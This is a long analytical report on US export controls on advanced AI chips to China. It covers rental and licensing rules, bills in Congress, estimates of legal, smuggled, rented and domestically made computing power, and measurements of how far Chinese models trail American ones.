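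Sellers must find out who uses the data centers they supply, including how the operator checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller may not simply go ahead. Under Holland & Knight's reading in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule then presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use.

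The checks also have to go beyond the direct customer. BIS treats computing power as going to a Chinese company if, for example, a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model on the Chinese company's behalf. The rule covers this obvious use of an intermediary, but a chip seller may struggle to find out what its customer's customer is training.

One type of use is exempt. A data center may provide any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption doesn't cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance could rent chips to choose which videos people see but not to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, so enforcing this limit depends on honest reporting or on someone monitoring the work.

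The control also appears to leave out data centers inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents American chips in a data center there would then face no license requirement under this provision.

#### Licenses by country

The rule also requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the chips will be used. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and it can add other countries to the list. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports each month on the products, quantities and parties. Microsoft could equip its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it would need one to rent Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of the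 center's computing power.

In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favorable group of countries, citing the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). But only approved organizations there can receive advanced AI chips without a license.

| Destination or user | License for advanced AI chips | Review policy |
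|---|---|---|
| China, Macau, other arms-embargoed countries, and companies with headquarters there | Required | Presumption of denial; case by case for slower chips, such as the H200, going to China or Macau |
| Foreign data centers that provide those companies with more than 12 million TPP | Required, except for recommender systems | Case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, except for American-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
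| Other countries on BIS's lists for national security or missile concerns | Required, except for some close partners | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for approved organizations | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, including most US allies | Not required for the destination alone | None |

For the five newly listed countries, BIS will consider how effective each government's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Governments that want chips therefore have a reason to police diversion themselves. The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

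#### Chips that foreign factories make to order

A Chinese company could also avoid buying Nvidia's chips by designing its own and hiding its identity from the factory. BIS already told factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise or knew that BIS trusted the designer. The November rule removes two ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a restricted country or one of the five newly listed ones.

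BIS also requires a factory to have a license to ship an advanced AI chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorized the chip's designer. This affects some friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

### Does BIS have the power to restrict renting?

BIS used to hold that renting out computing power was not an export. It took that position in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The provider ships no chips, software or technology to the customer, who only sends in work and receives results.

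The new rule tries to avoid this problem by regulating the hardware. BIS has clear authority over a chip's export and later transfers abroad, so the rule treats a forbidden rental as a forbidden use of the chip. WilmerHale doubts that this settles the matter. BIS had earlier asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. The request suggests that BIS thought it lacked that power, and a data center operator facing heavy losses could argue this in court.

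BIS now also maintains that the 2023 wording "for an entity" always covered chips that a Chinese company bought through others, or a data center in which it used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats this as a retroactive prohibition, since many companies had believed that their rentals were legal. They now have to choose between reporting something they thought was allowed and risking an investigation.

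### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but had not become law when the November rule appeared. If enacted, it would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The Chip Security Act would help enforce export rules by requiring exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location, so that a chip sold to Malaysia could not move to China unnoticed. The November rule instead relies on sellers to ask questions and data centers to answer truthfully. Location checks would help against smuggling but not against forbidden rentals, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it to be.

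The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in 2025, but the final law left it out. The supply certification in the January 2026 rule has a similar purpose, though BIS could withdraw that rule without congressional approval.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, soon after the administration opened the way for H200 sales to China. The administration had earlier reversed itself on the H20 within three months, which helps explain the bill's appeal to supporters.

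### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Supporters of denying China advanced chips include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act. They argue that computing power is what China's developers lack most, so selling it to them would give away the main American advantage. The argument is strongest while chips are scarce, because a sale to China then leaves fewer for American developers. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang argued for selling, as did David Sacks when he advised President Trump on AI. Both sides include people with money at stake, since Nvidia wants customers, while Anthropic competes against Chinese developers and needs chips that other buyers also want.

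Critics of denial reply that after four years of controls, China is only six to nine months behind, by Sacks' own estimate, and that it gets much of its computing power by renting or smuggling chips. This shows that China can partly get around the controls, but the gap might have been even smaller without them. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted supplies.

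Huang and Sacks argued that denying China American chips would backfire by making it independent of them. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive for them to switch. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and the practical experience it needs to improve. Selling them chips somewhat worse than the best would then keep them dependent while preserving an American lead.

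This argument has some force for software, but China was seeking independence long before the controls. In 2014 its government set the goal of building a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. When the H20 became available again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of it, which suggests that they saw the danger of dependence as clearly as Sacks did.

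For now, Huawei struggles to make enough chips. As long as it can sell every chip it makes, American sales would add to China's supply without taking much business from Huawei. The dependence argument could become stronger if Huawei solved its production problems and had to compete for customers.

The other argument for sales is that Chinese customers help pay for American research. But Nvidia can currently sell the same chips to other buyers, so it doesn't need China for that revenue. The January 2026 rule requires a seller to certify that American customers have enough chips before it exports any to China. If they do, the exports bring in extra revenue without depriving American developers of chips. While those developers are still waiting for chips, the certification is hard to make honestly, and a sale to China mostly redirects a chip that another customer would have bought.

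## How does China get computing power in spite of the rules?

Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 to China were small in 2026, even after the January rule made them possible. Chinese companies also buy smuggled chips, rent American chips in data centers abroad, and buy chips made in China. Only legal sales appear in a seller's published accounts. Estimates for the rest are based on court cases, customs records and news reports. The highest estimate for rented chips is more than ten times the lowest.

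### Legal imports

The last chip that China bought legally in large quantities was the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy the 2023 rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales. Together they could do as much arithmetic per second as about 220,000 H100s, which would have cost $7.5 billion at their release price. Chinese buyers therefore paid more than twice as much for the same arithmetic speed, although the H20's fast memory partly made up for this when they ran models.

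According to one forecast, legal imports would supply about 60% of China's new computing power in 2026 with the faster H200 on sale. That now looks far too high. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in mid-July that deliveries were still negligible, although the United States had licensed more buyers. In August, China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

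Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave analysts the latest sales figure on November 17. She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That would be about 70,000 chips at the H100's release price. The figure is consistent with a Reuters report, in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. An H200 counts as one H100e, so 70,000 would be 3.5% of the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

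The same report said another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large imports. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $34,000 each, the chips would have cost about $20 billion, eight times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter, and deliveries before that had been negligible. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the report's two anonymous sources overestimated the number. If the number is right and Beijing lets the chips in, they will add 30% to China's end-of-2025 stock.

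The US and Chinese governments were both holding back the H200. CNA cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials were willing to approve limited purchases for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. Kress said on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was permanent.

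Chinese companies are still ordering slower American chips that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. The companies could still cancel these orders, and governments could block the deliveries. But if each card had the H20's arithmetic speed, 3 million would provide about 450,000 H100 equivalents, more than six times the computing power of the Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter.

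### Smuggled chips

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Dealers can advertise these servers openly because selling them is legal inside China, although getting them there is a crime under American law.

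Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. One counted the chips that leave the legal supply chain ("diversion"), and the other counted the chips on sale in China ("resale"). Epoch AI reasoned that the two totals should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China.

#### Counting diverted chips

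Epoch AI collected accusations of chip diversion from indictments and journalists' investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100e total: servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). Courts had not yet ruled on most of the accusations, but a plea deal supports one of the smaller ones, which involves 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global.

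Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated accusations and for chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment changes the estimate far more. If a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, every 100,000 H100e in known cases implies a true total of 400,000. The total would be a million at a detection rate of 10%, and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI used 25% as its middle value, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators are thought to detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The detection rate for smuggling may be quite different. Epoch AI's median estimate was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

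Even the formal indictment in the Super Micro case leaves it unclear how many servers reached China. Prosecutors accused several employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. But they specified only $510 million worth that had arrived there, all shipped in April and May 2025. Elsewhere the indictment alleges that most of the front company's servers went to China through brokers, because the company had nowhere to put so many. Epoch AI put the amount that reached China at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

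#### Counting chips on sale in China

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, it used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors that year and spoken to 25 of them, while the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops and spoken to 11. Some dealers told reporters they sold dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers because the final user arranges the import. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

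Combining the two methods produced the median of 660,000 and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than the range from either method alone, which makes sense only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the methods share some of their evidence. Both use five of the same smaller cases, and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in chip sales during the H20 ban repeatedly mentions Super Micro servers, some of which may be the ones in the indictment.

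CNAS earlier estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000. The similarity is only weak evidence for either estimate, since Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. Measured in H100 equivalents, the gap is wider, with 103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 480,000 H100 equivalents, three times its 2024 figure. It attributes part of the increase to the H20 ban, which gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

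#### Evidence from customs and purchasing records

Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or on what dealers tell reporters. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments consistent with smuggling, but the gap could also have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries may know only their next stop. A server that travels from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong can therefore cause a gap without anyone lying. The statistics also don't show how many of the servers contained controlled chips.

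C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, published *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* in September 2026. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, in about six months. One buyer, a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry, contracted for four A100s.

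These purchases total about $15 million, a tiny part of a trade that Epoch AI estimates in the billions. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and companies planning to train a frontier model do not usually publish tenders. The records show that Chinese state institutions get small numbers of restricted chips through ordinary purchasing, but are not a good basis for estimating the size of the whole trade.

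Prosecutions have increased too. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department announced that they had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. The arrests may have reduced the flow of chips. That could explain why the price of H200 servers tripled, but so could a rise in demand.

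### Renting chips abroad

Signs that a Chinese company used a banned chip do not always mean that the chip was smuggled. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese models with published weights. The researchers found numerical patterns that suggested training on Blackwell chips. The developers could have used smuggled Blackwells in China or rented Blackwells in Malaysia, which the rules generally allowed until November 2026.

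The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Some Chinese companies probably also rent from data centers inside the United States, but much less is known about this. Carnegie suggests that they prefer other countries because the US government can more easily monitor activity on its own territory.

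*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The main American cloud companies own 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, and the paper estimates how much of this Chinese companies could be using after American AI laboratories have taken their share. The cloud companies do not publish the actual figure and, as far as the author knows, do not give it to the US government either.

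The upper bound of 9 million H100e is best read as a limit on what the cloud companies could supply, because Chinese companies could hardly afford to rent that much. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 and part of a second data center costs at most $50,000 a year per H100e. At half that price, 9 million H100e would cost $225 billion a year, more than twice what Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026.

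ChinaTalk's figures are much lower. Its April 2026 estimate implies at least 930,000 H100e of rented chips, but its November estimate implies only about 500,000, which is below the supposed lower bound of 670,000. The fall probably reflects the quality of the data more than any change in what Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs to make cloud companies identify their customers, even if it doesn't intend to stop those customers from renting chips, because it cannot otherwise tell how well its controls work.

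The reaction to the November 2026 rule restricting these rentals also suggests the rentals matter. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. At $34,000 per H100e, that revenue would correspond to 1.3 million to 1.8 million H100e, although some of those chips would have gone to other customers in the five countries that now need licenses. Kress expected no loss of revenue, because other buyers were already waiting for the chips.

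### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. It is also under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of sending some of its chips to China. It therefore appears in estimates of both rented and smuggled chips, so those estimates have to be kept separate.

According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As of November 17, 2026, neither department had announced charges against the company or Huang.

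The suspicion that chips are missing comes mainly from the press. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 111,000 H100e is based on the 50,000 unaccounted for, which are mostly Blackwells. Some of these may have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found would be equivalent to about 190,000 H100e if they were the same mix of models as the missing ones. If Megaspeed rented all 86,000 to Chinese customers, it would supply between a fifth and two fifths of the rented computing power that ChinaTalk's figures imply.

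Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked but no AI chips, according to an Indonesian official who spoke anonymously in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone on to China, possibly by private jet. The claim that most of the hardware went to Indonesia is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's count, which placed almost two thirds of the chips at Megaspeed's own sites.

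Other investigations have also been inconclusive. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and their inquiries continue. C4ADS traced a complicated chain of owners who "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

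In November 2026 the case became a scandal for Nvidia. News organizations reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that American intelligence officials suspected her of working for China. On November 8 he told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate with Nvidia's investigation. He resigned on November 12, as ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reported.

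The allegation of spying remains unproven. American officials disagree about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Beijing denies trying to spy on Jensen Huang, and Nvidia's board said that it had no reason to think anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Jensen Huang had personally lobbied President Trump to allow more chip sales to China, but NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether Alice Huang influenced his lobbying.

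Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If that is true, enforcement of the export rules depends partly on how well trade talks are going.

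### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on the Chinese company SMIC to manufacture them. SMIC lacks the best machines for lithography, the process that uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. Those machines print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, and prints each of the finest layers in several passes. This works, but every extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last.

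Extra steps also create more defects, which lower the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). This affects AI chips more than most because they are large. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the average number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. A chip of 6 square centimeters would have a yield of 55% with 0.1 defects per square centimeter but only 17% with 0.3. Designers can make some defective chips usable by switching off the faulty parts. Still, a factory with a low yield gets far fewer chips from the same machines, and it cannot easily buy more if export controls cover the machines too.

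High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Tiny vertical wires connect its stacked layers, and a fault in any layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of surviving assembly, only 66% of the stacks will work. SK Hynix and Samsung have years of practice making these stacks, but the United States has restricted sales of their memory to China since December 2024. Chinese companies such as CXMT are trying to make their own.

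These limits help to explain why Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be under 4% of Nvidia's. That could still be over 40% of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold in 2026, from 22 million H100e, new chips will add about 35 million. Nvidia's 60% share of that would be 21 million, so Huawei's output, at 4% of Nvidia's, could be as high as 850,000. Even half that amount would be six times the 70,000 or so Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter.

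These chips are also less useful for frontier training than the total implies, because H100e doesn't account for their weaker memory, networking and software. Huawei also hasn't gathered them on the scale of the largest American sites. Its Horinger data center has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power a Chinese developer can get in one place without foreign chips.

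### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster, as SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reported. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Market share is also a poor measure of self-sufficiency, because Nvidia's share falls if the US government stops it from selling chips, even if Huawei makes no more than before.

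Some researchers with no commercial stake agree with part of his argument. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) cites Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who said that the controls slow down Chinese AI companies but are "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the whole domestic market.

But extra customers do little for Huawei if it cannot fill its existing orders. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers had been unable to keep up with demand and that developers still preferred Nvidia. To make more chips, Huawei and SMIC need better machines, higher yields and more memory, and American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory make all three harder to get. The claim that export controls strengthen Chinese industry therefore applies only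 to the restrictions on selling AI chips to China, which help Huawei.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports also count against the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent. Beijing had already banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. A defender of Huang's view could plausibly reply that four years of controls had convinced Beijing not to trust American suppliers, and that by 2026 it was too late to change its mind. That is an argument against having imposed the controls in 2022, but it does not show that lifting them now would work.

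China's chip supply will depend largely on whether Chinese companies can replace the equipment and memory they cannot buy. Triolo thinks supply could start to improve in 2027, because these companies have had four years to develop alternatives. Epoch AI projects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Both could be true. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales have, it will be about six times larger in 2028 than in 2026. Huawei's output could then rise by about half and still fall from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's.

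China also still depends heavily on foreign suppliers in the wider chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. The controls have probably strengthened China's desire for independence and increased Huawei's sales, but so far there is little evidence that they have brought China closer to matching American supply.

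### How large is each source?

The amounts in this table cannot be added together. The smuggling estimate covers chips that accumulated over several years, the rental estimate covers chips in use at one time, and the others cover new supply in a year or less.

| Source | Estimate | Period | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | About 70,000 H100e, from Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion | Late July to late October 2026 | How many of the chips entered mainland China, and whether Beijing will admit those stored in Hong Kong |
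| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Total by the end of 2025 | How much smuggling goes undetected |
| Chips rented abroad | Roughly 500,000 to 930,000 H100e, from ChinaTalk's figures; another estimate allows up to 9 million | In use during 2026 | Cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers |
| Chips made in China | Up to about 850,000 H100e from Huawei | New production in 2026 | SMIC's yields, the supply of memory and the size of Nvidia's output |

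## Can a state with fewer chips still build or copy a frontier system?

The United States has a little over seven times as much AI computing power as China, but most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind the best American ones. American officials attribute much of this to distillation, which here means training on American models' answers. Chinese officials credit their own country's science. The explanation matters for whether China can keep up, because a developer that relies on copying could lose access to the models it copies but would keep any good methods of its own.

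### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. Using this index, Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed them by 7 months on average, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

In a newer analysis, from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that models with published weights ("open-weight" models) lagged closed ones by an average of four months. This also serves as an estimate for China, because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for errors in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the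 results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials.

That rule is generous, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. The average difference was 8 points on the index. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

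CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, which it had committed to before seeing any results. CAISI gave each model an ability level and each task a difficulty level, with the difference between the two determining the model's chance of success. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, it looked as good as American models only two months old.

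The choice of tests explains the disagreement. In one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model solved 97% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to well-known public tests but not to tests the developer has never seen. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may not run them well.

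#### Cyber tasks

The best open-weight model in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, it matched American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched American models released seven months earlier. The institute gives the seven-month figure less weight because it tested few simulated networks and none had active defenders. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

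Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best of them on its cyber index. A model that far behind can still do harm. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

#### Has the gap closed?

Some measures show almost no gap between the United States and China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The report also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's index. A 2.7% lead is hard to interpret, because a small difference in score can represent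 many months of work if scores rise slowly. The report counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

The strongest case for parity with American systems is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's general text ranking, at a 40% lower cost.

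A week later, the British and American institutes published much worse results for Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's software, compared with 76% for the leading American models. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the American models 28.5. The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests. The public versions would have refused some of the work.

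Kimi K3 was therefore at the frontier in one kind of programming and far from it in another. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the gap depends on the task, and distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap, used for all the figures above, is the age of the American model that China's best model now matches. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, and nobody can measure it until China does so. The two can differ a lot after a sudden advance. UK AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose gains in cyber ability were among the largest it had seen.

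### How can a sevenfold gap in chips become a gap of months?

Computing power grows so quickly that a state with far fewer chips may be only a few years behind in its supply. If American computing power grows by a factor of g each year and China has one seventh as much, China now has what the United States had ln(7)/ln(g) years ago. If g is 2.6, the recent yearly growth factor for the world's total, the lag is about two years.

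Better methods shorten the lag. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, and developers in both countries have the same methods. Then g is 2.6 × 3, or 7.8, and the lag is about 11 months. Two thirds is a guess, but a yearly cut of one half still gives a lag of only 14 months. A sevenfold shortage of chips should therefore put China about a year behind. Most measures show a lag several months shorter than that, and chips and shared progress do not explain the difference.

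#### One training run needs few chips

A country's total stock of chips is also a poor guide to whether it can train one good model. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If an H100 sustains a fifth of its rated peak, it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months. At that rate, fewer than 2,000 H100s, or about 0.1% of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, could have trained Kimi K2.5 in three months.

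American training runs are larger but would still need only a small share of China's chips. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would need about 21,000 H100s for three months. By its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, that model would need about 160,000 H100s over the same period, or 8% of China's stock. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 have similar scores on the Capabilities Index, between 147 and 150. Kimi K2.5's developers, who had the advantage of going second, reached that level less than six months after GPT-5, apparently with about a ninth to a twelfth of the computing power.

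#### Methods spread

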